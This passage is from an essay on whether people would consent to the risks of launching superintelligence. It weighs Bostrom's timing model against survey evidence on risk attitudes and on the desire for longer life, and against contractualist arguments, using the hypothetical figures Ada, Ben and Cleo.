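Bostrom also considers the case where the people with influence over a launch are always neither very old nor very sick. They would do best to wait for decades, and by then a new group of healthy middle-aged people might have replaced them, with the same reasons for delay. Growiec and Prettner feared that the people in charge would be too bold because of their temperament, whereas Bostrom's deciders would be too slow because of their age and health. A company head in his forties could have both biases, which would make him an even worse stand-in for Ada.

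People also care about one another. An old woman might want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren. Bostrom answers that the young love their parents and grandparents too, and that the two effects might roughly cancel. This is plausible for a planner who adds up everybody's interests, but less plausible for each person's own cut-off, which is what an argument from consent needs. Suppose that Ben is Ada's grandson, that each counts the other's years as much as their own, and that success adds 20 years to both lives. Together they have 66 years without AI and 106 with it, so both now have a cut-off of 38%. Ben's has risen by 13 points and Ada's has dropped by 39, because most of the years they could lose are his.

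### Which age group is worse off

A planner who has to choose one launch date for everybody might give extra weight to some people's interests. On a prioritarian view, a benefit matters more when the person receiving it is worse off. Bostrom argues that such a view generally favours an earlier launch, since the sick and the poor gain most from it. But it is not obvious whether the old or the young count as worse off, and he considers four answers.

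| Measure of how badly off someone is | Who gets priority | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Few years left to live | The old | Earlier |
| Few years lived so far | The young | Pulls towards later |
| A short life in total | In rich countries, mostly people around 80 | Earlier |
| Not yet having had a full life of about 70 years | The young | Considerably later |

Bostrom rejects the idea that people are better off just because they have already lived longer. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it. If what matters is total length of life, the 10-year-old's claim is no stronger, because both would otherwise die at the same age.

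If recent trends continue, the total would also have the odd effect of giving the old priority over the young among people now living in rich countries. People now around 80 would have the shortest total lives, because today's children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. Most people are younger than 80, so priority would generally rise with age. In poor countries, where many infants die, Bostrom thinks the effect is unclear.

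The last row of the table shows what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. Ada has already had a full life by this standard, while Ben has not. The centuries that success might bring are worth much less, though better living conditions would still count for something. Ben's interest in a later launch gets extra weight, and an early launch would risk the ordinary lifespan he could otherwise probably expect. He now gets the priority that Ada had because of her few remaining years, and the best launch date moves considerably later.

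Bostrom thinks the view rests on a confusion. Old age now brings pain, loneliness and failing powers, so extra years at 90 understandably have limited appeal, but by assumption superintelligence would restore people's health. He adds that many very old people value their lives highly even now. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

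This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that years after 70 are worthless. It is weaker against the milder view that Ada's extra centuries would be wonderful for her but nobody should risk Ben's first 70 years to get them. Bostrom mentions a related idea from medical ethics, "fair innings", that people who have not had a normal lifespan have a stronger claim to treatment than people who have. However the planner assigns priority, giving some people's interests extra weight is a judgment about fairness. Giving more weight to Ada's interests might justify overriding Ben's, but it does not show that Ben would agree.

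### The critics

Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, where a commenter objected to the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can be read as the share of people the launch is expected to kill. The commenter imagined a launch that would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% the 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find this monstrous, but in the simple model it is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. It is arguably better, since the survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

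Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only that a launch raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to distinguish between killing people and allowing a technology to advance, even if the numbers match. A lottery would also leave people with very unequal fates, which some egalitarians would mind. These answers are sensible, but they make it harder to turn the model into an argument from consent. Before the outcome is known, each person's prospects are the same in both cases, so someone who cares only about her own prospects would accept both or neither. If real people would accept one and refuse the other, their choices depend on something besides their own prospects.

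Other comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concern what the model omits. One commenter wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that they may want to live in a world they understand. The same commenter complained that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes and lets a social planner schedule the operation. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform her regardless of who decides. He also said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, only as one part of a more plausible mixture. His point about the patient is right for surgery, but with a shared risk there is no single person who both bears the risk and makes the final decision.

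Even a mild concern for future generations changes the results a good deal. Another commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the average person launches after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. If she accepts a tenth less life expectancy, she can wait nearly 22 years, which halves the risk to about 16%.

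The objection most relevant to consent comes from the mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he finds excessive, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He has admired Bostrom for years, and was shocked that a philosopher best known for stressing the interests of far-future people ignored them in this paper. He also sees the paper's stated limits as a way to escape responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may well act on.

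Bostrom's disclaimer is a partial answer, since a paper that recommends no policy does not need to say who should approve one. But Häggström's test could easily give a different result from Bostrom's average. In the ten-year example above, the average person does better with a launch now, while most people would do better to wait. If people were informed and purely self-interested, most would therefore vote to wait.

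Häggström also doubts that people are self-interested in the way the model assumes. He expects that most people, if asked, would refuse a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question bizarre. One could reply that they are confused about their own interests, but Häggström calls that paternalism and won't accept it when it means a large chance that everyone dies. He has no survey to support his guess about what people would say.

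## Surveys and experiments: how much people differ

Surveys offer some evidence about what people want, which Charles Jones and Bostrom had to assume and Häggström had to guess. Economists have measured willingness to take risks in very large samples, and pollsters have asked people whether they want much longer lives and more advanced AI. Few of these researchers had a global catastrophe in mind, so their results are only indirect evidence about hypothetical consent.

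### Risk attitudes around the world

The broadest evidence comes from the Global Preference Survey, presented in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018). In 2012 the polling company Gallup interviewed 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population. Each person chose five times between a sure sum of money and an even chance of winning a fixed prize or nothing. The interviewer raised the sure sum each time she chose the lottery and lowered it each time she chose the money, to estimate the sum she valued as much as the lottery. She then rated her general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the researchers combined the two results into one score. They express differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average.

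People in sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.34 standard deviations above the world average in risk tolerance, and people in Western Europe 0.11 below it. The ten most risk-tolerant countries are all in Africa or the Middle East. Yet differences between countries account for only 9% of the variation in scores. The rest is variation among people in the same country. Some of that is random error in the answers, but even a very pessimistic assumption about the error would raise the countries' share only to about 27%.

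Sex and age add little to a prediction of an individual's risk attitude. Women scored 0.17 standard deviations below men on average, and they scored lower in 95% of countries. Scores also fall with age, and by Falk and colleagues' estimates, someone of Ada's age scores about 0.87 standard deviations below an otherwise similar person of Ben's age. That is a big difference between averages, but two people picked at random from one country typically differ by more, about 1.1 standard deviations if scores follow a bell curve. Country, sex, age and self-rated maths skill together explain 17% of the variation, so someone who knew all four facts about Cleo would still know little about her risk attitude.

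These scores rank people but do not show how cautious they are in absolute terms. A German experiment is more useful for that. In *Individual Risk Attitudes* (2009), Dohmen, Falk and colleagues first used ratings from 22,019 adults in the German Socio-Economic Panel, an annual survey of the same households. These adults rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Five was the most common answer, but answers covered the whole scale, and about 7% chose 0. Interviewers then visited 450 other adults at home and offered each of them twenty choices between an even chance of €300 and a sure sum, which rose from nothing to €190. Each participant had a one-in-seven chance of being paid the result of one of their choices.

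The lottery pays €150 on average, so a risk-neutral person should accept about that much in place of it. About 78% of participants would accept less, 13% were roughly neutral, and 9% wanted more. By this test, Ada and Ben, who are both risk-neutral, are in a small minority. A defender of hypothetical consent who wants to imagine one typical person should therefore imagine someone more like Cleo.

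Choices like these don't give a γ suitable for Jones's model, whose cut-offs depend heavily on it, because the estimate varies with what the participant has in mind. Suppose a participant would swap the lottery for €100. If she considers only the prize, her γ is about 0.4. If she treats the money as an addition to a year's spending of €20,000, her γ is nearly 100, because only an extraordinarily cautious person would worry about such a small change to her budget.

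The experiment suggests that an even spread of γ between 1 and 3 is too narrow. The 22% of participants who were risk-neutral or risk-seeking have a γ of zero or less on either reading. If they felt the same way about their whole livelihoods as about €300, which is a large assumption, more than a fifth of people would accept a risk above the 35% Jones calculated for someone with nearly logarithmic utility.

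In Jones's model, richer people accept less risk from AI because they have less use for extra money. In the German panel, people with higher incomes said they were more willing to take risks. Both could be true, since Jones gives rich and poor the same γ, but income alone is then a poor guide to who would take the gamble.

### Growing more cautious with age

A single survey cannot show whether old people are cautious because they are old or because they grew up in harder times. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Attitudes Across the Life Course*, tried to separate the two explanations with repeated interviews, from 1993 to 2011 in the Netherlands and from 2004 to 2011 in Germany. Age and birth year together determine the interview year, so no statistical method can estimate the effects of all three without further assumptions. The researchers assumed that the interview year matters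 mainly because of the economy, and they replaced it with that year's economic growth.

On that assumption, willingness to take risks falls by about 0.023 standard deviations with each year of age, and more slowly after about 65. The fall over ten years is about half the gap between men and women. The decline also appears when the researchers follow the same individuals over time, although it is smaller in the Dutch data. A shorter planning horizon does not seem to explain it, because it hardly changes when they adjust for how often people think about the next ten years.

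Between 20 and 65, the decline in risk tolerance is about one standard deviation. Someone in the middle of the range at 20 would be about as cautious by 65 as the most cautious sixth of today's 20-year-olds. So Ben will probably not stay risk-neutral, and risk-neutral 85-year-olds like Ada are even rarer than risk-neutral 20-year-olds. Another study of the German panel, with 44,076 people aged 18 to 85, found that the changes can differ from one area of life to another, according to the Max Planck Society's *Risk-taking propensity changes, especially in young adulthood and in older age*.

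### How weakly the measures agree

These results are based on the assumption that a person has a single risk attitude that a good question can uncover. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) give strong reasons to doubt this in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They gathered data on 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk attitude, which fall into three types: questions about how willing people are to take risks, questions about how often they do risky things such as smoking or gambling, and observations of what they do in lotteries and similar tasks.

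If two measures capture the same attitude, they should put people in roughly the same order. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other. The average correlation between measures was 0.17. Self-ratings agreed with one another best, at 0.41, while the correlation between measures of different types was about 0.1 or less. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* explains that researchers often expect a correlation of at least 0.5 between measures of the same thing. If scores follow a bell curve, two measures with a correlation of 0.17 agree about 55% of the time on which of two people is more cautious, compared with 50% by chance.

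Measures of risk tolerance disagree partly because some are noisy. Bagaïni and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of the variation in people's choices in lotteries and similar tasks reflects real differences between people, compared with about 60% for self-ratings. But noise does not explain most of the disagreement, because the standard correction for it raises a correlation of 0.1 between self-ratings and lottery choices only to about 0.26.

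This is compatible with the German experiment, in which people's self-ratings did predict their lottery choices. Among 450 people, a weak link can be statistically clear and still be a very poor guide to any one person's choices. In the larger German sample, Dohmen and colleagues also compared how well different questions predicted what people did. The general question was the best all-round predictor of behaviour such as owning shares, being self-employed and smoking. But a question about health risks predicted smoking better, and questions about other areas likewise predicted behaviour in those areas better than the general question did.

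If that pattern holds, the best way to learn how someone would respond to a particular gamble is to ask about that gamble. None of the 14 areas of life that Bagaïni and colleagues distinguish closely resembles a risk that everyone dies, and the lotteries and similar tasks cover only financial decisions such as investment and insurance. Someone might be willing to risk her savings but much less willing to risk her life. Jones's γ describes only her attitude to financial risk and Bostrom's curvature only her attitude to risking her life, and a defender cannot simply infer her curvature from her γ.

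Dworkin's doctor could justify the transfusion because he had good reason to think that this patient would want it. A defender of AI risk who wants to say the same about Cleo needs to know her attitude to risk, and no current measure can establish it with much confidence. Cleo may have a definite attitude that better instruments could one day measure, but that doesn't help anyone who has to say now what she would agree to.

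This problem affects averages less than individual scores, because random errors tend to cancel out in a large group. The difference between men and women appears in dozens of countries, and the German researchers found much the same decline in risk tolerance with age in lottery choices as in self-ratings. So it is reasonable to say that old people are on average more cautious than young people, but not that a particular 85-year-old is.

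Even a perfect measure might not yield the number the models need. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a bet with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most prefer the chance of $5 million. In both cases the riskier option swaps an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so no assignment of utilities to the sums can make the swap bad in the first case and good in the second.

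No value of γ describes someone who chooses like this. She values certainty for its own sake, so her answer about AI may depend on how safe life without AI seems to her. She may refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe if a theorist describes the alternative as an ordinary, secure life, but the same extra 1% may bother her less if he reminds her that she already faces a chance of nuclear war or a terrible pandemic. Her hypothetical consent would then depend on which description the theorist chose.

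### Who wants a much longer life

In Bostrom's model, and in Jones's when AI also lowers mortality, the main benefit of success is more years of life, but people differ in how much they want those years. In 2013, for *Living to 120 and Beyond*, the Pew Research Center asked US adults whether they would want treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Of those asked, 38% said yes and 56% said no. Among people aged 50 and over, 34% said yes, compared with 42% of younger adults. Men were more likely than women to say yes (43% to 34%), and Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely to than white respondents.

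About 68% of Pew's respondents expected that most people would want the treatments, although most respondents did not want them. This is awkward for hypothetical consent, because it shows how easily people misjudge what others would accept, even their neighbours. Two-thirds also expected that only the wealthy would have access, and someone who believes that has less reason to take a risk for the treatments.

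The wish to live longer was modest in Pew's *New Survey Examines Public's Views on Aging*. The 2,012 respondents hoped to live to a median age of 90, about 11 years beyond US life expectancy at the time, and only 9% wanted to live past 100.

Other polls have found the same differences between groups. For Theos and the Faraday Institute's *Scientific Immortality* (2022), YouGov asked 5,153 people whether they agreed with the statement "I would like to live forever if scientists were able to engineer it." Agreement fell with age, and 25% of men agreed, compared with 12% of women.

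In another YouGov poll, of about 1,200 people, 19% wanted to live forever and a further 42% wanted to live longer than normal but not forever, according to *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*. The pollsters promised nothing about health. Psychologists asked about 900 US adults whether they would take a pill that would let them live forever at their current age. One group was under 30, and the other two were on average in their early seventies and late eighties. The three groups answered similarly, Robitzki reports in *Only One Third of US Adults Would Take an Immortality Pill*. But both older groups said that if they had to stay at one age, they would choose one decades younger than their own.

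People answer very differently when the question includes good health. In a survey of 1,000 US adults commissioned by National Geographic, 61% said they would pause their biological age at a particular year if they could (McKeever 2026, *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*). In an informal online poll of Americans in early 2025, two-thirds said yes to living forever in perfect health and youth, with the freedom to change their minds if they got bored.

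| What the question offered | Would want it | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Living forever, with no promise about health | 19% | 65% preferred a limited life |
| A pill to live forever at one's current age | 33% | 42% |
| Treatments to live to at least 120, with health left vague | 38% | 56% |
| Pausing one's biological age | 61% | no figure |
| Living forever in perfect health and youth, with the freedom to stop | 66% | 14% |

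These polls used different samples and span thirteen years, so they differ in more than wording. Still, their results range over 47 points, about six times the gap between Pew's older and younger respondents. Much of that range probably comes from what people imagine a longer life would be like. Pew deliberately left open how healthy a 120-year-old would be, and many people presumably pictured decades of frailty. In National Geographic's survey, 64% said they would accept a shorter life if it spared them physical and mental decline. Worries about society seem to matter less, since answers hardly changed when the informal pollster added that overpopulation and inequality would not be a problem.

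The effect of the wording partly supports Bostrom's view. He assumes that superintelligence would restore people's health, so the last row of the table is closest to his scenario, and he can say that the lower figures reflect a mistaken picture of old age. He also remarks that what people say they want may differ from what is in their interests. But even with perfect health, youth and a way out, a third of people did not say yes. Extra centuries are worth nothing to the 14% who said no, so they would have no reason to risk their lives for them.

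People may also want a longer life without being willing to give up much for it. When National Geographic's pollsters asked what people would give up for ten more healthy years, a third said alcohol, 16% would delay retirement, 15% would give up their favourite food, and nearly a fifth would give up nothing. By the simplest life-expectancy calculation, Ben should accept up to a 14% chance of immediate death for the same ten years, which is hard to reconcile with refusing to give up a favourite food. Some respondents may not have taken the question seriously, but extra years at the end of life may also be worth much less to people than the models assume. In the same survey, after hearing that longevity treatments might cause uncontrolled cell growth or cancer, 48% wanted trials to go ahead only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly.

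### What people of different ages think about AI

Most polls on AI omit the gamble. When the informal pollster asked Americans whether building superintelligent AI would be a good idea, 6% said it would and 75% said it would be a bad idea. AI that improves itself had more support, with 12% in favour and 69% against, although many researchers expect it to lead to superintelligence. People who call superintelligence a bad idea may dislike gambling, but they may also expect a very high risk or no benefit for themselves. A defender of hypothetical consent could therefore say that these people are uninformed. The pollster published no results by age.

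The best evidence on age comes from *Support for AI Development*, a daily survey by Jason Jeffrey Jones (2026), a sociologist at Stony Brook University. Since April 2024 he has asked eleven Americans a day how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence," and by the end of May 2026 he had 8,551 answers. On a scale from −3 to 3, support averaged 0.99 in the first thirty days. It rose until about April 2025 and has fallen since, averaging 0.46 in the last thirty days.

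Jason Jones's estimates imply that support fell about 0.37 points a year faster among 25-year-olds than among 65-year-olds. Older people are now more favourable, though they were not at the start.

This fits the life-expectancy models, in which people with fewer years left have less to lose, but it is weak evidence for them. The statement mentions neither superintelligence nor catastrophe, and many people explained their answers by writing about lost work or the water and electricity that AI consumes. The difference in remaining years between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old was also about the same in 2024 as in 2026, so a gap that opened between those years must come mostly from something else. The young may have come to think a catastrophe more likely, in which case their larger stakes would begin to matter, but the survey did not ask about that. Only 412 respondents were 65 or older, so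 very few can have been Ada's age, and those who were had signed up to take surveys online.

In this survey, Jason Jones used the same 0–10 question about willingness to take risks as the German panel. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.20 more points of support for AI, while each extra decade of age went with 0.04 more over the whole period, so one point on the risk scale went with as large a difference as fifty years of age. Men were also more favourable than women, at 1.34 against 0.67. The result for willingness to take risks is the clearest evidence so far that attitudes to AI depend on attitudes to risk in general, though people who like AI may also be inclined to describe themselves as bold.

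In December 2025 the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Older people were more likely to support regulating AI. Respondents also chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations, and they picked those that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. This preference was weaker among people with high incomes, a high level of education and professional or managerial jobs. That fits Growiec and Prettner's suspicion that the people who decide about AI are more willing to take risks than the public, although the heads of AI companies are a much smaller and more unusual group than well-paid professionals.

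Young adults do not consistently worry most about extinction either. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* estimates from a poll that a majority of Americans in every age group agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but that people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree. The models' assumptions imply that young adults, who have the most years to lose, should have been the keenest to reduce the risk.

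### Less to lose, and less appetite

As the life-expectancy models correctly imply, Ada has less to lose than Ben. In the surveys, people her age also tend to be more cautious and somewhat less interested in living much longer, and both lower her cut-off. Bostrom's formula shows how large these effects would have to be to offset her having less to lose.

With Bostrom's curvature of 0.26 and a success that brings 1,400 years, Ben's cut-off was 90% and Ada's 98%. For hers to fall to 90%, her own curvature would have to be about 0.57, well above Bostrom's high case. If success brought only 20 extra years, she would need a curvature of about 0.86 to match Ben. On these figures, growing caution with age probably does not outweigh having less to lose. But if Ben were as cautious as Cleo, with a curvature of 0.9, Ada would match him for the 1,400 years with a curvature of only 0.94. If most people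 are that reluctant to risk dying, a small increase in caution with age is enough to remove the difference between old and young. Nobody knows how to convert a drop of 0.87 standard deviations in a survey score into a change in curvature, so we cannot tell from the surveys which case is closer to the truth.

A weaker wish for a long life could change the cut-offs more than caution does. Suppose that Ada and Ben both want to live to 90, as the median American in Pew's survey did, and place no value on later years. Ada can already expect to reach 91, so success offers her nothing and her cut-off is zero. Ben can expect to reach 80 and would gain ten years, so his cut-off is 14%. The young man is now the one who should want the gamble, which reverses the models' prediction. Real wishes are less rigid, and Ada might well change her mind if she could be 30 again. But the example shows that the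 old would favour the gamble only if they want the extra centuries, and the polls leave that in doubt.

The web page *should we build asi* presents a gamble with a 90% chance of a utopia in which people live as long as they want and a 10% chance that everyone dies. No published study seems to have asked a proper sample of people about such a gamble and reported the answers by age. Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk therefore seems untested, as does the assumption in the models that older people would be more willing to accept.

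Such a study would not be difficult to design. Researchers could use the method of the Global Preference Survey, raising or lowering the risk of extinction depending on each answer. Five questions would locate each person's cut-off fairly closely. Researchers would need to randomly vary the benefits of success, since a promise of good health can change answers so much, and ask separately about launching now and launching in ten years. They would also have to recruit several hundred people over 80, probably by visiting them at home, because online panels include very few.

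## Contract arguments: can one person's refusal defeat the agreement?

Suppose researchers ran such a survey and found that nine people in ten would accept a 5% risk of extinction to get superintelligence. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare, as Harsanyi's chooser does, can let the nine outweigh the tenth. A theorist who appeals to agreement has more trouble justifying the risk, because the tenth person does not agree. Under contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), that person's refusal counts but is not always decisive.

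### Scanlon's test

On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A person can dislike a principle without having reasonable grounds to reject it, and two rules help decide whether she has them. She may object only on her own behalf, never on behalf of a group. She also cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens her if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

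Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates the rules with a case in which we could kill a man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. A utilitarian adds up the discomforts, which outweigh Bob's death if there are enough of them. A contractualist compares Bob's death with one person's discomfort at a time, and Bob's objection is always stronger.

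Rawls's parties choose without knowing who they are, but Scanlon's know their own circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, they take account of others because they want to be able to justify their actions to them. Cleo, a 20-year-old who hates gambling with her life, can therefore object on the basis of her own age and dislike of risk. Scanlon has since become less sure of the theory, writing in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) that developing a specific moral theory from the idea of justifiability to others "may well have been" a mistake.

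### Before and after the fact

Bob's death is certain, whereas AI brings only a chance of death. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses a case by Johann Frick that shows why this difference matters. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and only one of two vaccines can be made. Vaccine 1 would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so about a thousand children would die.

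Vaccine 1 is certain to leave each child paralysed and on crutches, while Vaccine 2 gives each child a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. If we judge after the fact, by how people actually end up, a child who dies has a stronger objection to Vaccine 2 than a child on crutches has to Vaccine 1, so we should make Vaccine 1. If we judge before the fact, by people's prospects, no child has reason to object to Vaccine 2, because each child's prospects are better with it. Most people think Vaccine 2 is the right choice. Frick and Aaron James therefore defend before-the-fact contractualism, which in its simplest form allows a risk if it improves each person's prospects. James's example is the rule that lets ambulances break traffic laws. It slightly raises everyone's risk of being hit by an ambulance, but anyone may also need one.

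Scanlon originally judged principles after the fact, but Suikkanen notes that he later moved to the before-the-fact view. That view also has awkward results. Suppose a mine in a field is certain to injure one of the hundred labourers about to work there. You could find it with a detector, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Before the fact, each labourer has only a 1% chance of injury, which counts for a tenth as much as your certain illness, so the view permits you not to search. Korbinian Rüger is among those who conclude that contractualists should reject Frick's version of the before-the-fact view and repair the after-the-fact view.

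The before-the-fact view also seems to permit a rule under which doctors pick a few people at random for painful experiments, since the medical progress would improve everyone's prospects. Frick answers that each step in carrying out a rule must be justifiable to each person at the time, and nobody could justify the experiment to an unwilling subject. If he is right, a general agreement to let companies pursue superintelligence would not justify every later step. A company that learned halfway through that its system was more dangerous than expected would have to justify going on.

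Frick's vaccine case assumes that the children's fates are independent, while a catastrophe from superintelligence would kill everybody or nobody. This difference doesn't matter before the fact, but it matters a great deal after the fact, because Endörfer thinks that a possible victim has an undiscounted objection only if it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer the harm. If each of eight billion people ran a separate 10% risk of death, about 800 million would die, and the after-the-fact view would normally forbid it. If they shared a single 10% risk, there would be a 90% chance that nobody died, so the view would not automatically forbid it. Endörfer developed his threshold for routine activities such as aviation, and he leaves open how to discount objections to less likely harms. Still, it would be strange to ban flights because they will kill one farmer while treating a 10% chance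 of killing everyone as a less clear case.

It is also doubtful that people's objections to an AI catastrophe should shrink in proportion to its probability. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends discounting objections by objective risk, not risk that only reflects our ignorance. Whether a particular system would kill everyone may already depend entirely on how its developers built it. A 10% estimate would then reflect only our ignorance, so it could not reduce anyone's objection to a tenth.

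### Ada, Ben and Cleo state their objections

In the crude calculation, success gives each person 100 years and failure kills everyone at once. If Cleo has the same curvature of 0.9 as in Bostrom's model, her cut-off is 5%, compared with 40% for Ben and 94% for Ada.

At a risk of 4%, everyone's prospects are better with AI. The contract argument is strongest here, because the justification works for each person separately and nobody has to be outvoted. At 10%, Ada can expect 90 years instead of 6, and Ben 90 instead of 60. But for Cleo the gamble is only as good as 35 years for certain, which is 25 fewer than she has now. Under the simplest form of the before-the-fact test, her refusal defeats the agreement.

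The rule about greater burdens could change that verdict. Cleo's objection to a launch is worth 25 years to her, while Ada's objection to a ban is worth 84. Cleo's caution strengthens her objection but does not give her a veto. On this comparison, her objection outweighs Ada's only when the risk exceeds about 35%, seven times her own cut-off. Ben's outweighs Ada's only above 67%.

Because people cannot pool their objections, the number of Bens and Cleos makes no difference. In the earlier choice between launching now at a 20% risk and launching in ten years at a 5% risk, most people would do better to wait. Ben's chance of reaching the long life is 94% if the launch waits and 80% if it does not. If Ada has a one-in-six chance of dying each year, her chance is about 15% if the launch waits and 80% if it does not. Waiting would lower her chance by 65 percentage points, whereas launching now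 would lower his by 14. The rule that keeps Bob from being outweighed by the slight discomfort of ten million people also keeps Ada from being outweighed by billions of younger people, so it favours launching at once.

That conclusion assumes that dying of old age for lack of a cure is the same kind of burden as dying because someone launched a dangerous machine. Scanlon does not measure every objection by how much well-being is at stake, and he suggests that we might accept principles on which "the positive value of saving others does not justify killing someone". If so, Ben has an extra objection to an early launch, since it might kill him, whereas a delay would only fail to save Ada. The case may depend on how much weight that difference deserves, which a contractualist has to judge without a formula.

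If humanity dies out, people who might have been born later will never exist, so they can have no objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The before-the-fact test therefore treats extinction as billions of individual deaths, each weighed separately. A parent who cares about her family line could raise that concern only as part of her own objection.

### The veto dilemma

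If the most cautious person decides, she will allow almost nothing. Among eight billion people, someone is bound to have a curvature of 1 or more and would therefore refuse any risk of immediate death. Her veto would also stop driving, aviation and building work.

Giving everyone a veto would not clearly lead to a ban, because forgoing AI also harms people, and Ada can object to a ban. If one person's refusal is enough to rule out an option, people can rule out both the launch and the ban, yet one of the two has to happen.

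Contractualists avoid this deadlock by comparing the strength of objections and overruling the weaker one. When two objections are equally strong, some contractualists let the number of people on each side break the tie. Endörfer gives the example of speeding ambulances that would kill one pedestrian but save two patients. The second patient can complain that prohibiting speeding would give her life no weight. When Ben's and Ada's objections are about equally strong, the far larger number of young people might therefore settle the matter.

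But people may reject a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. At a 10% risk, a contractualist may be able to tell Cleo that others' objections outweigh hers, but he cannot truthfully tell her that she would agree. A defender of AI risk who argues this way has replaced a claim about what people would choose with a claim about what they are entitled to complain about. That may still be a good justification of the kind Stark has in mind, but the idea that sensible people want the gamble no longer supports it.

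Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, proposes something between a veto and an average for dams, factories and other projects that rich organisations bring to poor communities. He argues that because people differ in their attitudes to risk, the people a project affects should take part in the decision. Where that is not feasible, whoever decides should be risk-averse about losses to the most vulnerable. His reasons include that the deciders have an incentive to take more risk than the people affected would want, and that the people affected have an incentive to seem less cautious than they are.

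Both incentives could easily arise in AI. A worker who fears losing an investment or a job offer has reason to sound enthusiastic, and a company has reason to believe him. But Jonker does not say exactly how cautious the deciders should be, and with AI it is unclear who counts as most vulnerable. Ada is very vulnerable to ageing, so caution about her losses favours a launch. A catastrophe would take ten times as many years from Ben as from Ada, so caution about his losses weighs against it.

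### An average as the ceiling

Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, thinks contractualists have paid too little attention to people like Cleo. She examines the before-the-fact approach and one she calls mutual constraint, both of which lead to thresholds for acceptable risk. She objects that neither accounts for differences in people's risk preferences, so some people could reasonably reject the thresholds.

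Frick's vaccine argument assumes that escaping certain paralysis in one leg is worth a 1-in-1,000 risk of death. Most people would probably agree, but a very cautious person might prefer the paralysis, and her refusal is a serious objection to the argument. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) notes that a growing number of decision theorists would not call her irrational, so showing that her refusal is unreasonable takes a further argument.

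Scharding's remedy, in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, is to calculate the population's average risk preference and permit only risk thresholds below it. This ceiling would restrain a planner or company head who is much more willing to take risks than the public, which is the bias Growiec and Prettner suspect. It is also based on people's actual risk preferences rather than an assumption that everyone is risk-neutral.

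How much protection it gives depends partly on how one takes the average. Suppose a population is split equally among the five kinds of people in the table of Jones's cut-offs, and AI brings only economic growth. Their cut-offs range from 0.6% to 35% and average 10.5%. The boldest group pulls the average up so far that the other four would refuse a risk that high. Averaging their values of γ instead gives 2.5, which corresponds to a cut-off of 2.9%, and two groups would still refuse that risk. Both ways of averaging are reasonable, but the first gives a ceiling more than three times as high as the second, and neither ceiling gets everyone's agreement.

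People who are more cautious than average could accept such a ceiling for many ordinary risks. If a power tool is more dangerous than Cleo likes, she does not have to buy it. She cannot avoid some other risks, such as traffic, but she meets thousands of them in her life, and a rule that is too bold for her on one occasion may suit her on another. With superintelligence, she cannot stay out of the gamble, and if it fails she will have no later chance to benefit from the same rule.

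Averaging people's attitudes to risk also doesn't address differences in their stakes. If Ben and Ada have the same attitude, averaging doesn't change it, and they still disagree about when to launch. Scharding's proposal is a fairer way to choose one attitude for a whole population than leaving the choice to the people who run the laboratories. But someone much more cautious than average can fairly ask why she should find the average any easier to accept than the thresholds Scharding criticises.

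### Are age, illness and caution personal tastes?

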